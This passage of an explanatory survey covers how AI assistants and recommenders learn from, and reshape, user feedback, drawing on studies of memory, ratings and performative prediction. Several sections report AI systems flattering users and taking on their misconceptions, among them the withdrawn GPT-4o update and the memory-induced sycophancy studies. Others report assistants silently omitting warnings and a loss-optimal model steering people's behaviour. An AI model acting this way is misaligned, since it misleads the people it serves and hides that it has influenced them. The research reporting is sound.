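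Newer methods learn instead from what changes after the user gives feedback. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, compare a language model's internal activity while it writes its first reply with its activity while it writes the reply after the user's feedback. They average the differences across a user's conversations and add a multiple of the average to the model's activity when answering that user's later questions. A single follow-up may correct a fact or move on to a new task, but they assume that a stable preference remains after averaging.

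In the summary example, the change is useful to learn from because it always points in the right direction. It equals $(1-\lambda)$ times the distance from the draft to what the person wants, so anchoring only makes it too small. But it measures the person's preference relative to a particular assistant's output. Someone who always asks for shorter answers may do so only because their model is wordy. If the operator switches to a model that writes 300 words by default, a stored instruction to cut 200 would leave this user with 100-word answers.

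The loop adds another problem if the assistant keeps learning after it has adapted. Suppose there is no anchoring, and the first conversations show that the person wants 200 words removed. Once the assistant removes them, the person asks for no further change, and the log records zeros. If the assistant averages these zeros with the earlier requests, it starts to undo its own adjustment. The average settles at a cut of 100 words, and the person keeps asking for another 100. To avoid this, the assistant has to add its own adjustment to each observed change before averaging. Wang and colleagues estimate a user's direction from conversations with an unadjusted model, so their test does not have this problem.

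That test used 40 simulated users, each a language model playing the person described in a public LinkedIn profile. Another model judged the answers from that person's point of view. On new topics, the best version of the method raised the Elo score, a chess-style rating based on pairwise comparisons, from 1364 to 1605 for the smaller of two models. On the usual scale, that gap means winning about four comparisons in five. This is good evidence that revision requests contain a signal that carries over to other topics, but weaker evidence about real people, who may be more or less willing than simulated users to settle for something close to the draft.

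### Suggested wording

Writing suggestions put the assistant's words into text that it may later read as the user's own style. Suppose a person who writes unaided opens 30% of their emails formally. An email assistant suggests an opening each time, and half the time the person accepts it without much thought. If the assistant always suggests a formal opening, 65% of the emails they send will have one, 50% from accepted suggestions and 15% from the person's own choices. If it always suggests an informal opening, the formal share will be 15%.

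An assistant that suggests whichever opening is more common in the sent mail will therefore keep suggesting the one it started with. Two copies that start with different openings will end up with opposite user models of the same person, and neither will correct itself. If the assistant instead suggested formal openings in proportion to their share of the sent mail, that share would drift back to 30%, as the formula predicts. The error in the rating example slowly corrected itself only because the assistant displayed its estimate unrounded, and rounding an estimate to a single best guess can make such an error permanent.

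Recording which words came from a suggestion would help. In this example, 30% of the openings the person wrote themselves are formal, so an assistant that used only those would get the right answer. But real users are more likely to accept a suggestion that matches what they were about to write. This brings back the selection effect, because the text they type themselves overrepresents the occasions when they disagreed with the assistant.

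### Approval that rewards agreement

Thumbs-up ratings can be distorted in a different way, because people may rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them, even if they would prefer to know that they are wrong. For example, a correct answer that contradicts the user might get a thumbs-up 60% of the time, while a mistaken answer that agrees with them might get one 70% of the time. Unlike the pull in the rating formula, this bonus for agreement does not fade as the prediction approaches the truth, so more ratings only increase the assistant's confidence that agreement works better.

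In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it, because the model had become too eager to agree with users and flatter them. OpenAI said the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It judged that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the combined changes had weakened the main reward, which had been holding this tendency in check. Trials with a small share of users had looked positive before the release, but they could not have exposed the problem reliably because they also measured what users liked at the time. Whether a system can learn to seek such approval deliberately depends on its learning target.

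### Notes the assistant writes about the user

Many chatbots now keep a memory, a set of short notes about the user that the system writes in one conversation and reads in later ones. The assistant decides what to record and how to word it, whereas in a rating log the person at least produces the entry.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people who had obtained their histories under European data protection law and donated them. It reports that the system created 96% of the memories unilaterally. The researchers searched the message before each memory for phrases such as "remember", "save" or "note that", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same proportion, 95.36%, in a larger set of 7,051 memory updates. These figures show who initiated the memories,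 but not whether the memories were false or people objected to them, and a phrase search would count a memory as unilateral if the person requested it in unusual words.

The study also reports that 84% of memories are directly grounded in user context. This figure is the average share of a memory's words that also occur in the user's history, which includes earlier memories written by the assistant. The overlap is 47% with the triggering message alone, 63% after adding the user's earlier messages in the conversation, 70% after adding memories from that conversation, and 84% after adding memories from past conversations. A quarter of the reported overlap therefore appears only when the assistant's earlier notes count as evidence for later ones. Dash and colleagues suggest that earlier memories may influence later ones.

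A memory can also be false even if it shares words with the user's messages. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the request could have been for a friend's party. The researchers asked GPT-4o to judge how well the full history supported each memory. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the ratings were low because GPT-4o could not see files the user had uploaded.

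Even a well-supported note can describe something the assistant caused. One memory recorded that the user had not known what a Gantt chart was and had learned that it is a project management tool. If the user learned this from ChatGPT, the note is correct, but the assistant changed what the user knew and not just what was recorded.

### How notes shape later answers

A stored note can affect answers well beyond the conversation that produced it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested five models with one line of memory saying that the user prefers short, simple answers. Between 4% and 16% of answers left out a critical piece of information with a neutral memory, compared with between 12% and 64% with the added line. The omissions occurred whether the user had stated the preference, the model had inferred it or a web page had planted it. If the chatbot that learns whether someone wants short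 answers leaves out a warning, a person who doesn't know it is missing has no reason to complain about the length, so the log records another accepted short answer.

Notes can also make a model more agreeable. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) gave models two weeks of context from 38 real users and measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more sycophantic with synthetic context not drawn from any user, so part of the effect may have little to do with learning about a person.

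In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer examined what happens when a note contains a mistake. For each of 598 questions about science, medicine and everyday morality, they used language models to write a conversation in which a user expressed a related misconception. They passed the conversations to three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, and then asked the original questions. Their main measure is the share of questions that a model answers correctly with no context but, once it has the memory, gets wrong in the direction of the user's misconception.

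GPT-5.2 switched to the user's view on 5.7% of the moral questions when it had the full conversation. When it had memories instead, it switched on 41.2% under Mem0, 34.3% under MemOS and 18.1% under Zep. On science and medicine questions, the rate rose only from 1.1% to at most 3.7%. Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the step that extracts notes from a conversation, because it keeps the user's claim and tends to drop the assistant's correction. Under Mem0, whether the assistant had supported or challenged the misconception made almost no difference.

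Zep, the vendor of one of the three systems, disputes this interpretation. In *Sycophancy is a design choice*, the company argues that much of the apparent sycophancy came from the researchers' prompt, which told models to answer solely from the memories. It also blames Mem0's extractor, which is instructed to ignore the assistant's messages. Zep has a commercial interest, but its point about the prompt is partly right. When Bensal and colleagues gave models the original conversation, the sycophancy rate on moral questions was 21.4% with the memory prompt and 12.6% with a minimal prompt. Using extracted memories also had an effect, raising the rate to 27.7% with the same minimal prompt. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a separate benchmark, also found that many memory systems did worse than the full dialogue.

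The effect is therefore real but depends heavily on the design of the memory system. Replacing Mem0's notes with a prose summary of similar length that tracked who said what reduced the rate on moral questions from 41.0% to 12.8%. Accuracy on a separate factual recall test rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.7%. However, the summaries covered short histories and could not reconcile new information with old, so Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as histories grow.

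Another remedy was to relabel the assistant's messages as the user's, so that Mem0 would include them in its notes. This halved the rate to 20.3%, but the notes often recorded the misconception and the correction as a single, contradictory view held by the user. The user model now included the assistant's statements as the user's own beliefs, which could cause errors in any later task that depends on what the user believes.

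The most effective correction in these experiments came from the user. When the simulated user accepted the assistant's criticism and admitted the mistake, the rate under Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. A real user can do this only if they notice that something is wrong. In *The Price of Agreement* (2026), a second study from Writer, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues gave models financial questions with invented user preferences that contradicted the correct answers, and most models failed. According to Writer's *How personalized context quietly degrades AI accuracy* (2026), models lost less accuracy when the preference arrived through a tool, as it would from a real memory system, than when it appeared directly in the prompt. But they were also much less likely to mention the conflict, so the user would receive a wrong answer with little sign that a stored preference had shaped it.

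## When the person changes or adapts to the assistant

Selection and anchoring can distort a log even if the person stays the same, but an assistant can also change the person, which is step 3 of the four-step loop. Someone who hears a lot of jazz may come to like it, and someone who always gets ready-made answers may lose the habit of looking things up. People who know that an assistant is learning from them may also choose their responses to influence what it learns. Their responses then depend on how they think the assistant works, even if their tastes haven't changed.

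### Interests that grow or shrink with exposure

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a person's interest in an item $a$ at time $t$ as a number $\mu_t(a)$, positive for interest and negative for dislike. When the recommender shows the item, the person clicks with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu_t(a)})$. An interest of 0 gives a 50% chance of a click, and an interest of 2 gives 88%. In the simulations, the response then changes the interest:

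$$\mu_{t+1}(a)=\begin{cases}\mu_t(a)+\delta(a) & \text{after a click,}\\ \mu_t(a)-\delta(a) & \text{after a refusal.}\end{cases}$$

If $\delta(a)$ is positive, a click makes the next click more likely and a refusal makes the next refusal more likely, so the person's interest tends to move away from zero. With $\delta=0.01$, a person who starts at zero is equally likely to end up loving the item or rejecting it. A person who starts at 0.1, and so clicks slightly more often than not, still ends up rejecting it about 16% of the time. Because the person's interest is itself path dependent, an assistant that started over with the same person at the same initial interest could end with the opposite user model, and both models would be accurate.

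Jiang and colleagues define two kinds of runaway interest. An interest is *weakly degenerate* if its distance from its starting value eventually exceeds any given bound, even if the interest keeps moving back toward that value in between. It is *strongly degenerate* if the distance grows without limit and stays large, which in this model means that the chance of a click approaches 0 or 1. For several items, the distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

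Their two theorems concern a single item that the recommender never stops showing. Apart from a technical continuity condition, weak degeneracy requires only that the user's interest always has a chance of rising when it is at or above some threshold, and a chance of falling when it is at or below that threshold. Strong degeneracy also requires a limit on how far the interest can move in one step, and that once the interest is far enough from zero, each step moves it further away by at least some fixed amount on average.

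The weak version of degeneracy is a poor warning sign because it is so easy to satisfy. Suppose $\delta=-0.005$, so that a click lowers the interest, as when someone tires of a song, and a refusal restores it. The interest then keeps returning to zero and spends over 99% of its time within about 0.2 of it. It still counts as weakly degenerate because, given unlimited time, an extremely unlikely run of refusals will raise it to any level. Only the strong version describes the process that people worry about, and it depends on the assumption that exposure reinforces an interest even when it is already extreme.

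### Accurate recommendations and fast drift

Jiang and colleagues simulated a person and 100 items to see how the recommender affects the speed of this process. They drew the person's starting interests at random between −1 and 1, and each item's $\delta$ between −0.01 and 0.01. The recommender showed five items at a time for 5,000 steps. They measured speed as the distance between the person's current and starting interests, divided by the number of steps, and averaged the results over 30 runs.

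Interests moved fastest under a recommender that knew every $\delta$ and showed the five items with the highest values. They moved second fastest under a greedy recommender that knew the person's current interests exactly and showed the five highest. Two bandit algorithms, which had to learn the interests from clicks and therefore explored, were slower, and random choice was slowest. Under every system except random choice, both the items shown and the person's strongest interests soon narrowed to five. In this model, an accurate user model changes the person more than an inaccurate one because it directs every exposure to items the person will probably click.

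In this set-up, interest goes to an extreme only for items with a positive $\delta$, about half of the total, although Jiang and colleagues state that it does so for every item. For the other items, the average step points back towards zero, so the strong theorem does not apply. The ranking of the systems does not depend on this.

In the simulations, adding some random noise to the greedy recommender's rankings sped up the drift, even though this exploration interrupts the repetition, because it helped the recommender find the item to which the person was most susceptible. Suppose the recommender shows one item at a time, and that item A starts at an interest of 0.9 with $\delta=0.001$, while item B starts at 0.5 with $\delta=0.01$. The greedy recommender always shows A, whose interest rises by about 4 over 5,000 steps. With enough noise, B sometimes appears. Its interest grows ten times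 as much with each click, so it soon overtakes A, gets nearly all the exposure, and rises by more than 40. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift again, because they spread exposure over more items.

In the simulations, the remedies that worked best were continuous random exploration and a catalogue that keeps growing, so that no item has to appear endlessly. How well a growing catalogue worked depended on the recommender. With Thompson sampling, the catalogue had to grow in proportion to time, and the two recommenders with perfect knowledge drove interests to extremes at every growth rate tested.

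People may also forget or outgrow an interest, which the model leaves out. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021) show in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems* that random fluctuations in interest do not stop the drift, but occasional resets limit it. Suppose a click adds 0.005 on average and the interest returns to its starting value once in every hundred steps. The interest then grows for an average of 99 steps between resets, so it rises by at most about 0.5, enough to raise the chance of a click from 50% to 62%. Whether real interests keep growing without limit therefore depends on how often people lose them, which neither paper measured.

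### Learning a bias from an AI

Experiments can test whether exposure to an assistant changes people. The main difficulty is telling whether a person has changed or is only anchoring on the assistant's answer. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) separated the two by recording each judgement before the participant saw the AI's answer to the same question, so any shift had to come from what the participant had learned in earlier rounds. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total.

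In the first experiment, 50 people looked at arrays of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 judgements gave that answer for 65% of new arrays. The network exaggerated the bias because the judgements were noisy, and leaning towards the more common answer improved its predictions. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time.

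Another 50 people then judged 300 arrays, seeing the network's answer after each of their own. Their share of "more sad" answers averaged 49.9% beforehand and 56.3% during the interaction ($d=0.84$, a conventionally large effect). It rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. People who instead saw other humans' answers showed no significant change. Part of the difference came from how the answers were labeled. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a human's, the share in the last block reached only 55.3%, and when they presented human answers as an AI's, it reached 54.6%.

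The second experiment asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots were going right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's own average error in that direction from 0.6 to 2.7 points ($d=0.28$). In a follow-up, 50 people who worked only with this algorithm shifted by 5 points ($d=0.72$). Participants thought it influenced them less than an accurate algorithm did, although the two effects were equally large.

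The third experiment had 100 participants and used pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men appeared in 85% of the pictures. Participants picked a white man as the likeliest financial manager in 32% of trials before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns went from 28% to 27%, and the difference between the groups was moderate ($d=0.46$).

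These results are good evidence that the user state can move within a single session, but they do not show the runaway process that Jiang and colleagues describe. The network learned from one group of people and influenced another, so it never learned from the judgements it had changed. Participants moved part of the way towards a fixed source, which is compatible with a process that stabilises. Glickman and Sharot also do not establish how long the changes last.

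### Smaller effects on political attitudes

Political opinions have been harder to move. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage, with 8,883 participants. In three of them, people watched an opening video and then chose up to four more. After each video, a "slanted" recommender offered three videos from the same side and one from the other, while a "balanced" recommender offered two from each. The fourth experiment assigned people to fixed sequences, some of which became steadily more extreme.

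The slant raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. It had little effect on their opinions, although each of the three studies could reliably detect a shift of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exceptions were in one study, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The opening video itself had larger effects on moderates. This suggests that the videos could persuade people, but that the slant changed too few of their choices to have much effect on their opinions.

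*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports a similar result from a field experiment that substantially reduced how much people saw from politically similar friends, pages and groups. The researchers concluded that these sources were not polarizing.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found that the effect of switching feeds depended on which feed people had been using. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 paid participants, all X users in the United States, to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved an index of opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Among the 3,759 who had been using the algorithm,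 switching it off had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties.

The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. If so, an experiment that only removes an algorithm can show no effect even though the algorithm had one earlier. This would explain some of the earlier null results, including those of Guess and colleagues (2023), who replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones.

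Two points complicate reading this asymmetry as path dependence. The people who had turned the algorithm off before the study were a self-selected quarter of the sample and may have been easier to influence. The list of followed accounts is also part of the platform's record rather than part of the person. Someone whose feed still contains accounts the algorithm suggested is still influenced by it, so their opinions might have moved back if the experiment had also reset the list.

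### Why the results differ

Participants in the face experiment had no earlier opinion about those arrays and little reason to resist a source that seemed competent, whereas most adults have heard arguments about gun control for years. According to the University of St.Gallen, where a co-author of the X study works, opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which may take much longer than a few weeks to change.

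The amount of exposure also differed. The neural network was biased in the same direction over 300 trials, whereas the slanted recommender changed the balance of at most four choices. Even with the largest step in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, five exposures would move an interest by only 0.05 and raise the chance of a click from 50% to 51.2%. An experiment lasting 23 minutes on average, like those of Liu and colleagues, therefore cannot rule out slow drift over thousands of recommendations, but it doesn't support it either. The step size in the simulations was also not based on data from people.

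Results also depend on when and how users are asked about their feelings. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), users reported warmer feelings towards their own political side and colder feelings towards the other after reading individual posts picked by an engagement-based algorithm than after reading posts from a chronological feed. Guess and colleagues asked about such feelings in general, between two weeks and three months after their experiment began, and found no significant effect. A reaction to one post can fade before a later survey but could still affect the log, since an assistant that learns from clicks records the reaction while it lasts.

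Evidence on chatbots is newer. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which answers that flattered or agreed with users made them less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. The same answers made users trust and depend on the chatbot more. Greater trust could also strengthen the anchoring effect.

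### Changes that people want

A change in the user can be beneficial. In the dots experiment, working with an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points ($d=0.32$), and people who worked only with that algorithm improved by 3.6 points ($d=0.64$). These people learned from the AI in the same way as those who picked up its bias.

Changes in taste are harder to judge than answers about dots, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. Someone with no interest in jazz might hear some good recordings and come to love it. The measure used by Jiang and colleagues records only distance from the starting point, so it would count this as drift towards an extreme, though the person might call it a discovery. Clicks on jazz could rise either because the person was always going to like it or because repetition made them like it. A recommender designed to keep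 $\mu_t$ close to $\mu_0$ would prevent this kind of discovery as well as manipulation.

### People who teach

The models so far assume that people respond to what is in front of them, but someone who knows that a robot is watching may act to inform it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person *literal* if they just pursue their goal, and *pedagogic* if they choose actions to teach the robot that goal. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is watching.

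In one example, a robot watches someone walk to learn whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is fine. If grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show the robot that it's allowed. If grass is forbidden, both stay on the pavement.

Suppose the robot starts out thinking that both rules are equally likely, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot calculates the probability that grass is allowed as

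$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times1}=\frac{1}{3}.$$

A pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, concludes that the value is zero because a teacher would have used the grass if they could. If the person was just walking, the robot has become certain on weak evidence and has no reason to ask. A literal robot, which doesn't assume the person is teaching, learns less than it could have if they were, but it is still uncertain and might ask.

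Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the less costly one when the person and the robot share the same payoff. Let $u_{PL}$ be the payoff when a pedagogic person works with a literal robot, and label the other three pairs in the same way, with the person first. Then

$$u_{PP}\ge u_{PL}\ge u_{LL}\ge u_{LP}.$$

The proof establishes each inequality in turn. First, the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot improve the outcome. Second, a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does, because the pedagogic person is trying to teach that robot. Third, the literal robot is the best response to a literal person, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot cannot improve the outcome.

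They also tested the robots on existing data from 60 people, who moved through a grid where each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. Some people earned points only for their own moves, while others knew that a learner would see their demonstration and that the learner's points would add to their bonus. Even with the people who were teaching, the literal robot inferred the safe colours at least as accurately as the pedagogic robot, though in that case the difference was not significant. One reason is that people teach inconsistently, and the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of those asked to teach. When the researchers simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy dropped to 90%, which explains only part of the gap.

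A model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse at inferring what they want. Milli and Dragan construct a case with two possible goals and nine demonstrations. One model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as a second model does, yet it assigns the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the second. The first model is better at predicting actions that only one goal could produce, but either model can identify the goal from those actions. The second is better at predicting the one ambiguous action, where the inference depends on the model. An engineer who chose the user model that best predicted the log would therefore get the one that is worse at inferring goals.

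### People who steer their recommendations

Users of recommender systems can have a similar motive. Suppose someone would enjoy a cat video, worth 1 to them, but believes that clicking it will fill their next ten recommendations with cat videos worth 0.2 each. If they skip it, they expect ten varied videos worth 0.5 each. Clicking is worth $1+2=3$ and skipping is worth 5, so they skip a video they would have liked. On a service that ignored clicks, clicking would be worth 6 and skipping 5, so the same person would click. Someone reading the two services' logs would draw different conclusions about whether this person likes cat videos, although their taste is the same.

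Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested whether people behave like this. They built a music player, recruited 750 people to use it, and analysed data from 657 of them. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip them. The player chose songs at random throughout, so differences between groups could not come from better or worse recommendations.

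The researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. Participants who were told about likes and dislikes used those buttons 11.7 times on average, compared with 6.4 times for those told about listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations made, on average, 3.6 more likes and dislikes and 3.0 more quick skips than those who did not, and they listened to each song for less time.

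Some of the first difference may come from participants doing what the instructions seemed to ask. However, Cen and colleagues point out that people told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less than people told nothing, although their instructions did not mention those buttons. The effect of expecting recommendations is harder to explain this way, since each person saw only one description of the study. If people were adapting to get better songs, the information about the algorithm should have mattered more to those who expected recommendations, but the researchers found no strong evidence that it did. They suggest that people rely on a general belief that likes matter most.

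In a survey afterwards, about 47% of respondents described how they steer algorithms in everyday life. This figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the written answers and its results varied widely across ten attempts. One person gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk music. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid getting too many similar ones, or used private browsing to keep a passing interest from being recorded. A standard user model would infer the wrong preferences for all of these people, including those who were trying to improve its recommendations.

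### Feedback that depends on the current policy

People may also judge an action by comparing it with what the assistant usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain tiles. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (severe punishment) to 50 (high praise). The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, it took a bad route, an acceptable but slow one, or the best one, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the acceptable route.

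The first step of that round was therefore the same action in all three groups. People whose dog had been bad gave it an average score of 9.8, compared with −18.3 from people whose dog had been acceptable and −10.8 from people whose dog had been good. A learner that assumed this step had a fixed value would estimate it as positive from the first group's scores and negative from those of the other two.

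MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles the *advantage function* from reinforcement learning,

$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s).$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total future reward expected from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total expected from following $\pi$ from situation $s$ onward. The difference measures how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour. If three routes are worth 0, 5 and 10, the middle route has an advantage of 5 for a dog that usually takes the worst route, 0 for one that usually takes the middle route, and −5 for one that usually takes the best.

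The experiment only partly matches the theory, which predicts neutral feedback for a dog that repeats its acceptable route. People punished the dog instead, perhaps because they had expected it to improve. The results are strong evidence that feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence for this particular formula.

The formula does explain why trainers praise less as a learner improves. Once the learner nearly always takes the best action, that action is no better than usual, so its advantage is close to zero. A learner that interprets praise as the fixed value of an action can mistake the silence for a drop in that value, and MacGlashan and colleagues describe a robot that unlearned a behaviour in this way. Their own algorithm, COACH, uses feedback as a direct adjustment to the policy, so silence leaves the behaviour unchanged. However, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop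 Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can perform poorly under three types of feedback, including feedback based on the advantage, and proves that a modified version converges for all three.

### Using a log with a different policy

Suppose someone's ideal answer is 300 words long. Their chatbot usually writes 600, so when it writes 400 they give it a thumbs-up. The operator then trains a new model on the log. If the new model already writes 300 words by default, training on that thumbs-up will push it away from the ideal, even though the same person would have given a 400-word answer from the new model a thumbs-down. The log is accurate, but the person approved of the 400-word answer because it was shorter than usual, and the usual length has since changed.

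In the notation used for selection effects, the response model was $P(y_t\mid\theta,a_t)$. For people who teach, steer or compare, it has to be

$$P(y_t\mid\theta_t,a_t,b_t),$$

where $b_t$ is what the person believes about the assistant and its policy. If the belief comes only from watching the assistant, as with a dog that has been bad for two rounds, an analyst could in principle reconstruct it from the history. But a log does not show that someone read an article about how the app works, or remembers how a different app behaved. In the music experiment, a single sentence of instructions was enough to produce a large difference in behaviour between people who heard songs from the same random pool.

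User adaptation also makes a randomised comparison of two policies harder to interpret. Cen and colleagues describe a platform that tests a new recommender and sees more likes. The platform would usually conclude that people prefer the new recommendations, but they might like them less and be pressing the like button more often to get the recommender to show them something else.

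## How early interactions determine later ones

Selection, anchoring and changes in the person all let an early interaction affect later entries in the log. This effect eventually disappears if each round of retraining shrinks the difference between two starting points. If retraining enlarges the difference, two assistants that start almost alike become very different, and later data may not reverse this. *Lock-in* is a state in which ordinary further interaction no longer changes the user model or the person.

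### One rule with three outcomes

Suppose an assistant shows someone two topics, A and B, and the person is equally likely to click on either. In each round, A appears with probability $p_t$ and so collects that share of the clicks. The assistant then sets the odds for the next round by raising the current odds to a power $r$:

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=\left(\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}\right)^{r}.$$

An engineer who wants to favour the more popular topic might weight each topic by the square of its latest click count, which gives $r=2$. Weighting by the count itself gives $r=1$, and weighting by its square root gives $r=0.5$. Each round contains enough clicks for random variation to average out.

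Suppose A's share starts at 0.55, perhaps because of a few lucky clicks before the first round. With $r=2$, it rises to 0.60, 0.69, 0.83 and 0.96 over four rounds. With $r=1$, it stays at 0.55. With $r=0.5$, it falls to 0.525, 0.513 and 0.506, so the effect of the lucky clicks soon fades. Each round multiplies the log odds by $r$, so an early difference grows if $r$ is above 1 and shrinks if $r$ is below 1.

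The timing of an accident matters most when $r=2$. If an accident cuts the odds of A by a third at the start, they fall from 1.22 to 0.81, and the process moves towards B instead. After four rounds, the same accident cuts the odds from 24.8 to 16.5, but the assistant is by then so close to lock-in that the next round still raises A's share above 99%. With $r=1$, the share stays where it started until an accident changes it, and a late accident changes it as permanently as an early one. The Pólya urn also preserves the effects of early accidents, but later ones have less effect because its record has grown.

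A real preference changes these results. If the person clicks on A 60% of the time and on B 40% of the time, the odds of A are multiplied by 1.5 in each round before the assistant applies the power. With $r=0.5$, A's share settles at 60% from any start, which happens to match the ratio of the click rates. With $r=1$, A's share approaches 100% from any start, so the starting share stops mattering but the assistant overstates the preference. With $r=2$, the outcome depends on whether A starts above or below about 31%. After six rounds, a start at 32% leads to 95% and a start at 30% leads to 4%, although the person prefers A in both cases.

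### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such loops. A prediction is *performative* if it changes the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, not the user state. The *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters $\theta$. If the samples were independent of the model, this distribution would be the same for every $\theta$.

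Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the loss, or error, of model $\theta$ on a data point $z$. The theory distinguishes two kinds of good model:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})}\,\ell(z;\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A stable model is the best fit to the data that result from its own use, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data that would result from its own use.

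Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast. A similar example for a user model is a person who, if left alone, would choose news over sport on 70% of mornings and 30% of evenings. An assistant predicts both frequencies, and its two predictions are always equally far from 50%, one above and one below. For each percentage point between a prediction and 50%, the person's actual frequency shifts by 0.2 points in the same direction.

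A model trained before the assistant had any influence predicts news on 70% of mornings. Using it raises the real frequency to 74%. Retraining on the new data gives a prediction of 74%, which raises the frequency to 74.8%. Repeated retraining settles at 75%, where the model is stable because its prediction equals the frequency that results from using it.

The optimal model predicts 83% for mornings, but the real frequency under its influence is 77%. Its forecasts are too extreme, yet its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. It does better because exaggerated forecasts make the person's behaviour less evenly balanced and therefore easier to predict. The model is "optimal" only in the sense that it has the lowest loss, which it achieves here by steering the person further from what they would have done alone.

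Ordinary retraining looks for stable models. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a stable model is also much easier to recognise than an optimal one. An engineer only has to check that no other model fits the data it induces better, whereas confirming that a model is optimal means comparing it with every other model on the data each would induce.

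### Why a stable model fits so well

An engineer who tests the stable model in the news example will find that it predicts the person will choose news on 75% of mornings, and that the person does. More data from the same assistant will show the same match. The original 70% doesn't appear in the new log because the assistant influenced the person's choice on every morning recorded there. The model fits well partly because it produced the data, which can leave the engineer in a confirmation trap, where every check supports the existing model.

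A process can also have several stable models. In the odds example with $r=2$ and no real preference, retraining leaves a share of 0%, 50% or 100% unchanged, so all three are stable in this sense. But even the slightest deviation from 50% grows, while small deviations from 0% or 100% shrink. A process therefore may not return to a stable model after a disturbance.

### When retraining forgets its start

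Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if people's response is weak enough. Three quantities enter the condition:

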